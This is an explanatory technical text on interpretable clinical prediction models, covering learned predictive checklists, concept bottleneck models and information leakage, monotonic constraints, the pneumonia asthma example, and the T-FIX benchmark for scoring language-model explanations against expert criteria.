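### Learning a predictive checklist from data

Expert panels write many of medicine's predictive checklists by hand. Others come from statistical models whose weights somebody has rounded off. Zhang, Ustun and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Optimal Predictive Checklists*, instead search the data for the checklist that makes the fewest mistakes. Their checklist predicts the outcome when

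λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + … + λ_d x_d ≥ M

Here x_j is 1 if the patient has item j and 0 otherwise, and λ_j is 1 if the checklist includes item j and 0 otherwise. The sum is the number of ticked items. If the checklist has N items, the rule is "at least M of N", which is an equal-weight formula with a cut-off.

Raising M produces fewer false alarms but more missed cases, the same trade-off that complicated the comparisons of diagnostic rules with doctors.

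Finding the best checklist is an *integer program*, a search for the best whole-number values that satisfy a set of constraints. The program chooses the items and M so as to minimize

missed cases + W × false alarms + ε_N N + ε_M M

W is the cost of a false alarm relative to a missed case. The two ε terms are too small to outweigh a mistake, so they only break ties in favour of shorter lists and lower cut-offs. To count mistakes, the program gives each patient i a variable z_i, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, and applies one of two constraints:

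- for a patient with the illness, B z_i ≥ M − (ticked items)
- for a patient without it, B z_i ≥ (ticked items) − M + 1

B is a number large enough that setting z_i to 1 always satisfies the constraint. If M is 3 and an ill patient has two ticked items, the right-hand side of the first constraint is 1, so z_i must be 1 and the program counts a mistake. With three ticked items, the right-hand side is 0, and the program sets z_i to 0 because it minimizes mistakes.

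An invented example with eight patients and three candidate items is small enough to solve by hand.

| Patient | Fever | Fast heart rate | Confusion | Sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 5 | yes | no | no | no |
| 6 | no | yes | no | no |
| 7 | no | no | yes | no |
| 8 | yes | yes | no | no |

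There are twelve possible checklists: three with one item, six with two items (requiring either one or both) and three with all three items. "At least two of three" makes one mistake, a false alarm for patient 8. Confusion alone makes two mistakes, missing patient 1 and giving a false alarm for patient 7. The other ten make between two and four mistakes.

Any rule that uses only these items will make at least one mistake, because patients 1 and 8 match on every item but have different outcomes. The example also shows how to measure the accuracy lost to an expert objection. If specialists rejected confusion as a criterion, the best remaining checklist would make three mistakes instead of one.

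### Knowing when to stop searching

Checking every possible checklist is impractical for real data. One task uses a questionnaire with 20 questions and four possible cut-offs for each, which gives about 8.3 billion ways to choose eight items. Solvers therefore consider checklists in groups. They calculate the fewest mistakes that any checklist in a group could make, and discard the group if the best checklist found so far makes no more mistakes than that.

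If the solver runs out of time, it returns its best checklist together with a lower bound on the mistakes of every possible checklist. The *optimality gap* compares the two:

gap = 1 − (lower bound ÷ mistakes of the best checklist found)

Suppose the solver in the example had proved that any checklist must make at least one mistake, but had stopped at the checklist that uses confusion alone, which makes two. The gap would be 1 − 1/2, or 50%, so a better checklist might exist. In this example one does, and when the solver finds it ("at least two of three", with one mistake), the gap falls to zero and the search ends.

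If the gap is near zero and the checklist is still too inaccurate, the designer knows that no checklist made from these items will fit the data well enough, and can allow a more complex model or give up. If the gap is large, the solver may have missed a good checklist. Zhang and colleagues reached a gap of zero on only one of their seven main tasks. On the other six, the gaps ranged from 54.5% to 83.2% after up to an hour of computing. For heart disease, the best checklist the solver found was wrong for 13.6% of the patients it was fitted to, and the bound did not rule out a checklist with an error of 6.2%.

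### The cost of the checklist form

Zhang and colleagues compared checklists of at most eight items with two less restricted models: logistic regression, which gives each item its own weight, and XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. They balanced the data so guessing would be wrong half the time. The table shows the percentage of wrong predictions for patients whose data was not used in training.

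| Outcome | Checklist | Logistic regression | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention deficit disorder (ADHD) | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Heart disease | 16.7 | 17.6 | 17.6 |
| Death after cardiogenic shock (heart failing to pump enough blood) | 22.6 | 21.6 | 26.3 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 33.9 | 33.0 | 36.6 |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | 8.7 | 8.0 | 4.6 |
| Death in hospital | 29.2 | 25.0 | 28.0 |
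| Death in patients with kidney failure | 33.8 | 30.9 | 25.3 |

The checklist was within about one percentage point of the best model, or slightly ahead of it, in the first four rows, and 4.1 to 8.5 points worse in the last three. The checklist's lead on heart disease is probably not meaningful, since the data covered only 303 patients and its error varied from 13.6% to 19.7% between test groups. XGBoost did badly on readmission because it had fitted chance patterns in its training data. Its error was 13.9% on the patients it had learned from and 36.6% on new ones.

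These differences measure the accuracy lost by using a few equally weighted items. They don't measure the loss from limiting a model to expert criteria, because the candidate items came from the data sets and no panel had to approve them. They also leave out any accuracy lost by turning measurements into yes-or-no items, since all three models received the data in that form.

The readmission checklist shows what the method produces. It predicts that a patient will return within 30 days if at least three of these six items apply:

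- at least one admission in the past year
- at least 14 bed days
- a stay of at least eight days
- chronic or uncontrolled pain
- mood problems in the past five years
- substance abuse in the past month

A patient with a nine-day stay, one earlier admission and chronic pain therefore gets the same positive prediction as a patient with all six items. Zhang and colleagues warn against reading such items as causes. Discharging the first patient two days earlier would remove a tick but might not make a return to hospital less likely. On a surgical checklist, by contrast, the team ticks an item because it has done something to protect the patient.

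The PTSD task was unusually favourable because the models had to reproduce the result of a 20-question form, which itself depends on how many symptoms reach a certain severity. Zhang and colleagues used the same data to build a shorter form that gives a positive result when at least four of its eight items apply. It agreed with the full form for 90.9% of new patients. They required it to miss at most 5% of positive cases, and it missed 4.7% in the data used to build it but 6.3% in new data. Agreement with the full form also doesn't establish that a specialist would diagnose PTSD.

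Designers can add expert rules to the program as constraints. For example, they can require any checklist that includes coughing to include fever as well, or require a positive prediction for every patient with both. They can estimate how much a rule reduces capability by comparing the best checklists with and without it, provided that the solver gets close enough to the best in both cases. Zhang and colleagues tested fairness constraints this way, using the patients with kidney failure. They limited the difference in false-alarm rates between groups defined by sex and race to 15 percentage points in the training data. Among new patients, the largest difference fell from 54.5 to 38.3 points, still far above the limit, while the overall false-alarm rate rose from 52.6% to 55.0%.

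### Continuous measurements, images and text

Temperature and lactate are numbers, so a checklist needs a cut-off for each. Zhang and colleagues' program chose from a few cut-offs prepared in advance. Makhija, de Brouwer and Krishnan (2022), in *Learning predictive checklists from continuous medical data*, made the cut-offs part of the search and tested the method on sepsis in intensive care. They summarized each patient's hourly records by averages, variability and last values, and kept the ten most informative features. About 37% of the patients in their samples had sepsis.

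With learned cut-offs, the checklist caught 40% of sepsis cases, compared with 12% when each cut-off was set at the feature's average. Its overall accuracy was 63.7%, compared with 65.0% for a small neural network. Predicting that nobody had sepsis would have been right 62.8% of the time, so neither model was close to being a useful alarm. Logistic regression caught only 14% of cases, but most of its gap with the checklist came from the two models using different thresholds for a positive prediction. When Makhija and colleagues adjusted logistic regression so that the same share of its alarms were correct as the checklist's, it caught 47%.

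Images, heart-rate traces and clinical notes don't come with ready-made checklist items, so in *Learning predictive checklists with probabilistic logic programming*, the same researchers, Makhija, De Brouwer and Krishnan (2024), train neural networks to produce them. Ordinary training makes many small adjustments and keeps those that improve the result, but a small adjustment usually leaves a count of yes-or-no items unchanged. ProbChecklist, their method, therefore gives each item a probability during training and calculates the chance that at least M items are true. With three items at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the chance that at least two are true is 0.80, and this changes smoothly as any of the three probabilities changes. After training, it converts each item's probability into a yes or a no.

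On medical abstracts, ProbChecklist identified tumour cases with 83.2% accuracy, compared with 81.8% for a neural network built on the same language model. It found 62% of the tumour cases, while the network found 7%. For deaths in intensive care, its accuracy was 77.6%, compared with 80.0% for a network that used all the available features. On the sepsis data, it did no better than earlier checklists.

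These checklists are easy to count but can be hard to understand, because the meaning of each item is learned by a neural network. In a test with pictures of handwritten digits, Makhija and colleagues set the correct answers using simple rules, including that the second picture shows an odd number. The method learned two items for that picture. Judging from the pixels that influenced them, one responded to a horizontal line or slight curve in the upper half of the digit, and the other to a vertical line. In the examples the researchers examined, both items were true only for 5, 7 and 9, so the checklist gave the right answer without an item that meant "odd". They had to inspect the pictures to work this out, as a physician would have to do to learn what a tick meant on a checklist made from scans.

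## Building expert concepts and expected directions into a predictor

ProbChecklist's items were hard to interpret because its neural networks could learn any feature that made the count give the right prediction. In a concept bottleneck model, the designer instead names every item in advance, such as "bone spurs" on a knee X-ray, and trains a network to recognize each one from examples that people have labelled.

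### From image to concepts to answer

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), which gave the method its name, defines the model as f(g(x)). The first stage, g, takes the input x (the pixels of the X-ray) and gives each concept a score, usually between 0 and 1. The second stage, f, predicts the answer, such as how severe the arthritis is, from these scores alone. Each training image needs the correct answer and a yes or no label for every concept.

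Training minimizes two losses. The concept loss penalizes wrong concept scores. If spurs are present and the model gives them a score of p, the usual penalty is −ln p, which is 0.11 for a score of 0.9 and 1.61 for a score of 0.2. The task loss penalizes wrong answers in a similar way. Joint training minimizes a weighted sum:

task loss + λ × concept loss

A larger λ puts more weight on predicting the concepts correctly. Designers can also train the stages separately. Sequential training fits g to the concept labels and then trains f on g's scores, while independent training trains f on the true concept labels. Only joint training lets the task loss adjust the concept scores, so a score may stop matching the concept it is named after if that improves the answer.

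The main practical attraction is that a person can correct a concept and get a new answer, whereas editing an explanation written after the answer would not change it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that f computes the log-odds of severe arthritis as −2 + 3 × spurs + 2 × narrowing of the joint. The model scores spurs at 0.2 and narrowing at 0.9, so the log-odds are 0.4 and the predicted chance is 60%. A radiologist who can plainly see spurs changes the 0.2 to 1, which raises the log-odds to 2.8 and the chance to 94%.

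In the original experiments on knee X-rays and bird photographs, bottleneck models made about as many errors as ordinary networks. Those results depended on good concept lists.

### The cost of an incomplete list

A strict bottleneck is guaranteed to match an unrestricted model only if its list of concepts is complete, meaning that the input X adds almost no information about the answer Y once the concept values C are known (I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0). Espinosa Zarlenga's *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) gives the example of recognizing reptiles from a list that omits scales. He argues that most real lists are incomplete because labelling is expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need.

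*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss by shortening the concept lists for two standard image tasks. Its strict bottleneck passes on only a yes or no for each concept. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | Concepts on the list | Strict bottleneck | Unrestricted network | Linear rule given the true concepts |
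|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 bird species | 112 | 69.6 | 68.6 | 100 |
| 200 bird species | 22 | 47.9 | 64.8 | 84.9 |
| 50 animal classes | 85 | 92.3 | 92.9 | 100 |
| 50 animal classes | 9 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 76.2 |

The full lists barely reduced accuracy, while the short ones reduced it by 17 and 24 percentage points. The last column suggests that the two losses have different causes. A linear rule given the true values of the nine animal concepts reaches only 76.2% accuracy, so the list itself is the main limit. The same test with the 22 bird concepts gives 84.9%, well above what either network achieved, so most of the loss on birds probably comes from mistakes in recognizing the concepts. A longer list with overlapping items can partly compensate for those mistakes.

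The effect of one missing concept is hard to isolate in real data sets, so *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) uses an invented task. The researchers set a rule that divided fictional robots into two types by their body parts, and models had to sort pictures of the robots. An unrestricted network was right 88% of the time. A bottleneck model with the seven concepts in the rule was right 84.5% of the time unaided and 92.0% after the researchers corrected all its concepts.

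They then replaced one concept, whether the feet were pointy or flat, with the six foot shapes in the training pictures. An annotator who had seen only those pictures might well have listed the same six. But 40% of the test robots had other foot shapes, so all six concepts were false for them. With every concept corrected, the model classified 77% of these robots and 92% of the rest correctly. Its overall accuracy of 85.7% was still below the unrestricted network's. Clinical criteria that list only the forms of a sign seen in past patients could fail in the same way, and a physician could not fix the error by correcting the listed items.

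Even a complete list of concepts can fall short if the second stage is too simple. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) gives the example of an answer that is yes when exactly one of two concepts is present. The two concepts determine the answer, but no weighted sum with a cut-off can express the rule, because the second concept would have to raise the total when it appears alone and lower it when the first is also present.

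### Leakage and side channels

Many bottleneck models do better than their concept lists should allow, partly because of *leakage*, which is information about the answer that a concept score carries beyond the concept's stated meaning. Suppose two bird species both have red wings, and the model scores "red wing" at 0.90 for one and 0.97 for the other. A reader would take both scores as a confident yes, but the second stage can use the difference to tell the species apart. In symbols, I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y), where Ĉ is the score, C is the true concept, and Y is the answer. A score can also leak information about other concepts on the list.

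Designers sometimes add such a route deliberately. A *side channel* adds unnamed variables z, which the network learns freely, so the answer becomes f(ĉ, z). When Marcou and colleagues added twenty of these variables to the models with the short lists, accuracy rose from 47.9% to 68.2% on birds and from 68.2% to 91.8% on animals. These results were about as good as those of the unrestricted networks, or better.

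The model can also come to rely mostly on the unnamed variables. When Marcou and colleagues used 500 of them on the bird task without special training, correcting the concepts left accuracy almost unchanged. The model still displayed its concept scores, which were about as accurate as before, but they had little influence on the answer.

In some designs, the names on the list have no effect. Several recent models compute concept scores as a weighted sum of image features and then compute the answer as a weighted sum of those scores. Two weighted sums in a row are equivalent to one, so with enough concepts the second can undo the first and use the image features directly. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced the concepts in such a model with random strings of letters, and separately with terms from Roman law. The model still classified more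 than 85% of the images correctly in a 100-category task. They recommend adding a nonlinear step before the concept scores, which makes accuracy depend on the choice of concepts.

### Whether leakage is a defect

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, treat leakage as a fault that designers should measure and reduce. They propose one score for leaked information about the answer and another for leaked information about other concepts. The basic objection is that a physician who reads the concept scores can no longer reconstruct why the model gave its answer. Corrections may also become unreliable, because changing a concept score can erase any leaked information it carried.

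Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a strict model with an incomplete list of concepts is inaccurate, and that leakage can be benign under two conditions. The extra information must cover what the list leaves out (*sufficiency*), and the information about each concept must be in the part of the model that a correction changes (*localization*). To encourage both, he adds a third training loss, which penalizes wrong answers after every concept is set to its true value.

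He tested this on birds with 22 concepts and 500 unnamed variables. The leaky model classified 73.3% of the photographs correctly and a strict model classified 47.6% correctly, while their concept scores were about equally accurate. He also compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five, and two training runs of the strict model shared 4.5. Without the third loss, the overlap was 2.0.

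This is good evidence that the named concepts played much the same role in the leaky model as in the strict one. It doesn't show what the other 500 variables contributed. The accuracy figures imply that the leaky model was right about at least a quarter of the photographs that the strict model got wrong. For many of those photographs, the named concepts probably don't fully explain the answer. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such explanations are partial but argues that they are still useful, since experts often explain their own judgments only in part.

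His two conditions are too weak to make corrections safe. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), which Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote, proves that correcting a concept can make the answers arbitrarily worse even when localization holds exactly and sufficiency almost exactly. Suppose a model always misses the red wing patch on young birds, and an unnamed variable indicates that a bird is young. The second stage learns that "no patch, young" means species A. When an expert notices the patch and corrects the score, the second stage receives "patch, young", a combination it has never received before, and may switch its answer to species B.

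Verghese and colleagues then corrected concepts one at a time, in 512 random orders, in bird models with 50 concepts each. Espinosa Zarlenga's third loss made the models better on average once every concept was correct. But in 91.2% of the orders, the model did worse at some point than with no corrections. Adding a penalty for any single correction that makes the answer worse reduced this to 51.4%, with hardly any change in accuracy. Most of the harm was small, but a busy physician will correct two or three concepts rather than fifty, so how the model does after a few corrections matters more than how it does after all of them.

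Leakage does more damage when software chooses or labels the concepts. In the robot task, Skirzyński and colleagues had an image model label the training pictures. The resulting bottleneck model was 71.9% accurate, and correcting all its concepts lowered this to 53.6%. Accuracy fell by a similar amount when they instead rounded the model's own concept scores to yes or no. Rounding doesn't change which concepts the model marks as present, so the lost accuracy must have come from extra information in the exact scores.

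Anyone checking a model's reasons needs to know how often the unnamed information determines the answer. Debot and Marra measure this by giving the side channel the same average signal for every input and counting how often the model's answer stays the same. A result of 60% would mean the side channel changed the answer in 40% of cases. They found that side-channel models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on the unnamed information, and that penalizing this reliance during training reduced it.

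### Where the accuracy comes from

Most of this evidence comes from a single collection of 11,788 bird photographs. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, examined what models trained on it had learned. In the usual version of the data, every photograph of a species has the same concept labels, including labels for the tail when the tail is out of the frame. These species-wide labels match annotators' records for individual photographs only about 82% of the time, but bottleneck models match about 95% of the species-wide labels. A model that reported only what was visible in each photograph would not score that high, so the models must partly be recognizing the species and filling in its typical traits.

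The concepts that annotators recorded for each photograph identify the species only about 37% of the time, whereas popular bottleneck models exceed 70%. To explain the difference, Saralajew and colleagues first tried to reproduce the models' answers from the displayed concept scores alone. One model, which represents each concept by a long list of numbers as well as a score, was using information it did not display. Its accuracy fell from 76.9% to 69.7% with the scores alone, and from 67.5% to 52.2% when they trained it on the labels for individual photographs.

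They then required each concept score to come from one small patch of the photograph. The accuracy that the scores supported fell from 72% to 43%, close to what the annotators' concepts support. Most of the extra information had therefore come from outside the patch, such as from the bird's overall appearance. The comparison is imperfect because the restricted network also differed in other ways and recognized the concepts less well.

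Small patches didn't ensure that the model looked at the right part of the bird. With species-wide labels, it often judged the body, wings and tail from the head, which is the best clue to the species. Training on labels for individual photographs greatly reduced this. In another test, the researchers blurred the part of the bird that a concept referred to. In the model that represents concepts by lists of numbers, this changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. But the concept's score fell by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a person reading the scores would have had little sign that anything was wrong.

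Saralajew and colleagues agree with Espinosa Zarlenga that some leakage can be useful, but they want developers to find out where the accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts. Their results also give a reason to label concepts image by image. A hospital would repeat the mistake in the bird data if it labeled every scan of a patient who had a disease with the textbook signs of that disease.

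The usual measure of concept accuracy can hide these problems. If 10 of 112 concepts are present in a photograph, a model that marks them all absent is right about 91% of the concepts. Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, instead measure what share of the concepts a model uses are present, and combine this with the accuracy of its answers and how few concepts it uses. They found that models often gained accuracy by relying on concepts that helped distinguish classes but were absent from the image. In a study with human participants, their combined measure matched people's trust in the models better than standard measures did.

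### Fixing the direction of an effect

Designers can also leave the inputs alone and fix only the direction of a feature's effect, with a rule called a *monotonic constraint*. For cancer stage, it requires that

risk(stage a, everything else) ≤ risk(stage b, everything else) whenever a ≤ b

In a weighted sum, this only means the weight on stage can't be negative. In models made of decision trees, the training algorithm rejects any split on stage that would give the higher stages a lower risk, and it limits later splits so they can't reverse the order. The model can still learn how steeply risk rises, where it levels off and how it depends on other features.

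The prostate cancer study by Vallon and colleagues shows why a designer might want this. It used records of 85,432 US patients diagnosed in 2004 and 2005, of whom 74.9% were alive ten years after treatment. In an unconstrained model trained on 68,345 of these patients, predicted survival moved up and down as tumour stage or PSA level (a blood marker of prostate cancer) increased. Some of these reversals occurred at values that many patients had, so a shortage of data can't explain them all.

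In their survey, the researchers asked the five clinicians how increasing each feature would affect the chance of survival if everything else stayed the same. They looked for features on which a majority expected a steady rise or a steady fall, and discussed these with their main clinical collaborator. Nine features remained, all expected to lower survival as they increased: age, other illnesses, four measures of stage, PSA and two grades of how abnormal the cancer cells look. The researchers put no constraint on the other 14 features, which included income and type of treatment.

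The constraints removed the reversals without reducing performance. With the largest training set, both models had an AUC of 0.77, meaning a randomly chosen survivor had a 77% chance of getting a more favorable prediction than a randomly chosen patient who died. With smaller training sets, the constrained model did better only at 100 or 200 patients.

Reversing the same nine constraints, so that predicted survival could only rise with age, stage and the other constrained variables, made the model perform significantly worse than the unconstrained one at every training size. The data were therefore consistent with the clinicians' directions but not with the opposite ones.

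Clinicians could not reliably recognize the model that followed their expectations. Six clinicians each compared the two models' predictions for 36 patients, 216 in total. For each patient, they saw one bar chart per model, showing the five most influential features and how far each had raised or lowered predicted survival. They preferred the constrained model 47.7% of the time (95% confidence interval 41.2% to 54.2%), which is consistent with guessing. They were more likely to choose it when the two charts differed more, but the evidence for this was only moderate (p = 0.031). They may have struggled partly because a wrong direction is visible only across patients. A chart for one man with stage 2 cancer doesn't show what the model would have predicted for him at stage 3. To check directions, a reviewer should look at the whole curve of predictions across a feature's values.

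### Why a constraint can cost nothing

Vallon and colleagues explain the equal performance by *underspecification*, meaning that many different models fit the same data about equally well. Two of the features in their study, tumour stage and overall cancer stage, tend to rise together. Suppose for simplicity that they are always equal. A model that changes its survival score by −3 for each step of tumour stage and +1 for each step of overall stage then makes the same predictions as a model that uses −1 for both, since both scores fall by 2 points per step. The first model wrongly links a higher overall stage to better survival, but no test on such data would expose the error. A monotonic constraint rules out the first model and allows the second.

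More generally, suppose the best possible model has error R*, and consider all models with error at most R* + ε. If at least one of them satisfies the experts' rule, imposing the rule raises the lowest achievable error by at most ε. A larger and more varied set of these models is more likely to contain one that experts would accept.

In the prostate study, the constrained and unconstrained models had the same AUC but gave individual patients different predictions, and adding more patients never made the predictions converge. The models could also perform differently in a hospital where the features are related in another way.

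For the same reason, a small drop in accuracy doesn't prove that a constraint is correct. In the robot task, having knees made one type less likely, but Skirzyński and colleagues imposed the opposite direction. A practitioner could plausibly make this mistake, since both types could have knees. The constraint lowered training accuracy only from 93.0% to 91.5%. It even improved accuracy on new pictures, because the network could not recognize knees and the constrained model ignored them. The damage appeared when people corrected every concept, which raised the unconstrained model's accuracy by about 8 points but the constrained model's by only 1 or 2.

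### Rudin's case for interpretable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin goes further in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), arguing that developers should stop assuming an interpretable model will be less accurate. She reasons that if many models are nearly optimal, some are probably simple enough to read. She adds that an explanation of an opaque model must sometimes be wrong, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace the model.

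Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, from up to 137 items. In data from Florida, three short rules based on age, sex and number of earlier offences predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS. The rules predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three.

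Rudin makes this claim mainly for tabular data whose columns already have meaning, and the medical evidence only partly supports it. The predictive checklists in the previous section roughly matched the best model on four tasks but were clearly worse on the other three. Images are harder, as the results with short concept lists show, because someone must first turn the pixels into meaningful features. Even when a good simple model exists, finding it may take too long. It makes sense to try an interpretable model first and measure how much accuracy it loses, if any, because we can't safely assume either equal accuracy or a large loss.

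An interpretable model can still contain a rule that no specialist would accept. Its advantage is that a specialist can see the rule and object to it.

### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes the standard example, a pneumonia model. In the 1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One method produced readable rules, including one that asthma lowers the risk of death, but doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

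The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The model had correctly learned the risk of patients who received that care. But to decide whom to admit, a hospital needed to know these patients' risk if it sent them home, and the records could not show that because hospitals had rarely sent them home. A hospital that used the model for this decision would have withheld the treatment that kept their death rate low.

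The project's most accurate model, a neural network, had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients. It had presumably learned the same pattern about asthma, which they could have corrected for, but they had no way of knowing what similar patterns it had learned that the readable rules had not revealed.

Caruana and colleagues later used the records of about 14,000 pneumonia patients to train a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature and a few pairs of features. The model was at least as accurate as a random forest, a standard opaque method, which supports Rudin's argument. It learned to predict lower risk for patients with asthma, but here a doctor could see the asthma term and remove or reverse it. Deleting asthma from the data before training would be less reliable, because the model could pick up the same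 pattern from related features such as other lung diseases.

A constraint that asthma can never lower predicted risk would prevent the error from the start. Unlike the constraints in the prostate study, it would probably make the model score slightly worse on past records, because patients with asthma in those records died less often.

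## Scoring language-model explanations against expert criteria

Doctors could object to the asthma rule because the model displayed it as a separate term. A language model explains its answers in ordinary sentences, and a busy hospital might receive thousands of these explanations a day. To check them all, the hospital would need an automatic way to compare free text with a list of expert criteria. Havaldar and colleagues built T-FIX to do this.

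### From image regions to written claims

T-FIX adapts FIX, an earlier benchmark in which Jin and colleagues scored groups of raw inputs instead of text. If experts have marked the important regions of an image, such as the organs in a surgical photograph, FIX scores a group of pixels by its overlap with the region it matches best. The overlap is the number of pixels in both divided by the number in at least one. For example, a group of 80 pixels that shares 60 with an organ of 100 pixels scores 60/120, or 0.5. For tasks without such markings, experts supply a formula that rates any group. FIX gives each pixel the average score of the groups that contain it, or zero if none does, and averages these values over all pixels.

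Text explanations are harder to score because they can repeat a point, include an invented fact or spread one piece of evidence over several sentences. Scoring them also requires written criteria. For the 2026 version of T-FIX, OpenAI's o3 model searched the literature and drafted a list of criteria for each task. Ten experts (five in medicine, three in cosmology and two in psychology) then removed wrong entries, added missing ones and revised the rest. One criterion for sepsis is that being over 65 makes the illness progress faster and death more likely.

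The experts left about 90% of the drafted criteria unchanged. The drafts may have been good, but the experts may also have overlooked missing criteria, since approving a plausible criterion is easier than noticing a missing one. They did not first write their own lists for comparison.

A second language model, GPT-5-mini in the main experiments, scores each explanation in four steps:

1. It splits the explanation into claims that each state one fact, and merges repetitions.
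2. It gives zero to any claim that the input doesn't support or that doesn't help explain the prediction. On average, 76.8% of claims pass.
3. For each criterion, it gathers the related claims and judges them together. They score 1 if they fully capture the criterion, 0.5 if they partly do and 0 if they don't.
4. Each claim takes the highest score among the criteria it relates to, and the explanation's score is the average over all its claims.

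In symbols, for an explanation with n claims,

score = (a₁ + a₂ + … + a_n) ÷ n

Here a_i is the largest s_k among the criteria k related to claim i, where s_k is the value (1, 0.5 or 0) from step 3. If claim i failed step 2 or relates to no criterion, a_i is 0.

The experts' objections shaped this procedure. An early version judged each claim separately, which failed for criteria such as SIRS that depend on several claims. Another version scored in steps of 0.1, but nobody could say how a 0.4 differed from a 0.6.

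Six doctoral students, all co-authors, checked 35 explanations. They rated the splitting 94% accurate, the filtering and grouping 87%, and the final scores 92%. Pairs of students agreed only moderately on the last two (a kappa of 0.40, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), which makes the accuracy figures less reliable.

### Low scores in medicine

Havaldar and colleagues tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 100 examples from each of seven tasks, using four prompts. One prompt asked only for an answer and an explanation, and the others told the model to reason step by step, to question itself, or to break the task into smaller questions. Each combination of model and prompt has an average score on each task, and the table shows the lowest and highest of these 24 scores per task.

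| Task | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate two properties of the universe from a map of its matter | 0.63 | 0.91 |
| Classify an astronomical object from its changing brightness | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| Rate the politeness of a message | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Name the emotion in an online comment | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Find safe and unsafe areas to cut in gallbladder surgery | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| Predict cardiac arrest from a heart trace | 0.22 | 0.68 |
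| Predict sepsis from emergency records | 0.30 | 0.56 |

The more elaborate prompts did not reliably raise the scores. Sepsis explanations lose some points because the expert criteria specify thresholds and counts. The claim that advanced age is a risk factor earns 0.5 because it omits the threshold of 65, and a claim citing a single abnormal vital sign earns 0.5 because SIRS requires two.

The sepsis experts accepted most of these partial scores, but they found explanations in which GPT-5-mini still treated fever and fast breathing as isolated claims. They also complained that the explanations confused risk factors with diagnostic criteria, and that real diagnosis is more flexible than any scoring system. A low score can therefore result from a rigid list of criteria as well as from a poor explanation.

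### Expert alignment and accuracy

Havaldar and colleagues found no consistent link between expert alignment and accuracy. They calculated the correlation for each task and prompt, averaged over the six models, and most results were small or statistically insignificant. With 100 examples, their test had an 86% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 but only a 52% chance of detecting one of 0.2, so a weak link may exist.

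On the astronomy task, Claude Opus 4.5 with the simplest prompt chose the correct object type out of 14 in 8% of cases, about as often as by guessing. Its explanations still scored 0.78. Explanations can score well despite wrong answers because step 2 checks only whether a claim supports the answer the model gave. An astronomer would consider a fast rise and slow fade in brightness relevant, even if the model then names the wrong object.

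In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the notes, laboratory results and scans of 300 patients from a public hospital in Johannesburg. For each patient, two specialists had agreed on a diagnosis and written down their reasoning. Three language models then scored every answer from 1 to 5 on several measures, including diagnosis and reasoning. The scores for diagnosis and reasoning were closely correlated (0.85) and never differed by three points or more. Bassett and colleagues conclude that the models were not merely matching superficial patterns.

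A simpler explanation is that a model scored well only if its reasoning matched the specialists' reasoning about that particular patient. If they diagnosed a stroke from sudden weakness on one side and a scan without bleeding, a model that diagnosed a seizure could not match their argument, however carefully it reasoned. T-FIX instead applies the same list of signs to every patient, so a model can cite signs from it and still reach the wrong answer.

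The paper is also inconsistent about what the jury saw. Under its scoring guide, the jury was to compare the model's reasoning with the specialists', but according to its methods section, the jury had no access to the specialists' reasoning. If so, the jury had to rely mainly on the specialists' diagnosis, which would link the two scores even more closely. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports a similar effect among AI graders that had the official answer. Removing the detailed criteria did not reduce the differences between the scores these graders gave different writers.

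The specialists' reasoning is also a doubtful standard in disputed cases. Bassett and colleagues had their most senior doctors re-diagnose the 20 patients for whom the models and the specialists disagreed most. Against these new diagnoses, nine of the ten models scored higher on average than the original specialists. The best model, GPT-5.1, scored 3.29, and the specialists scored 2.57. The sample is small and deliberately unusual, and the advantage was statistically clear for only two models. Still, the specialists' mistakes probably caused some of the models' low marks for reasoning.

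### An observation that is not on the list

T-FIX can also penalize a correct observation because its list of expert criteria may be incomplete. In this hypothetical explanation of a sepsis prediction, all four claims are true and describe factors that contributed to the prediction.

| Claim | Match with the criteria | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The patient is 78 years old | Full | 1 |
| Lactate is well above normal | Full | 1 |
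| The breathing rate is high | Partial | 0.5 |
| The spacing of breaths has drifted for two hours | None | 0 |

The explanation scores 2.5 ÷ 4 = 0.625. Removing the last claim raises the score to 2.5 ÷ 3 = 0.83, even though the explanation is then less complete and lacks the only observation from which the physician could learn something new.

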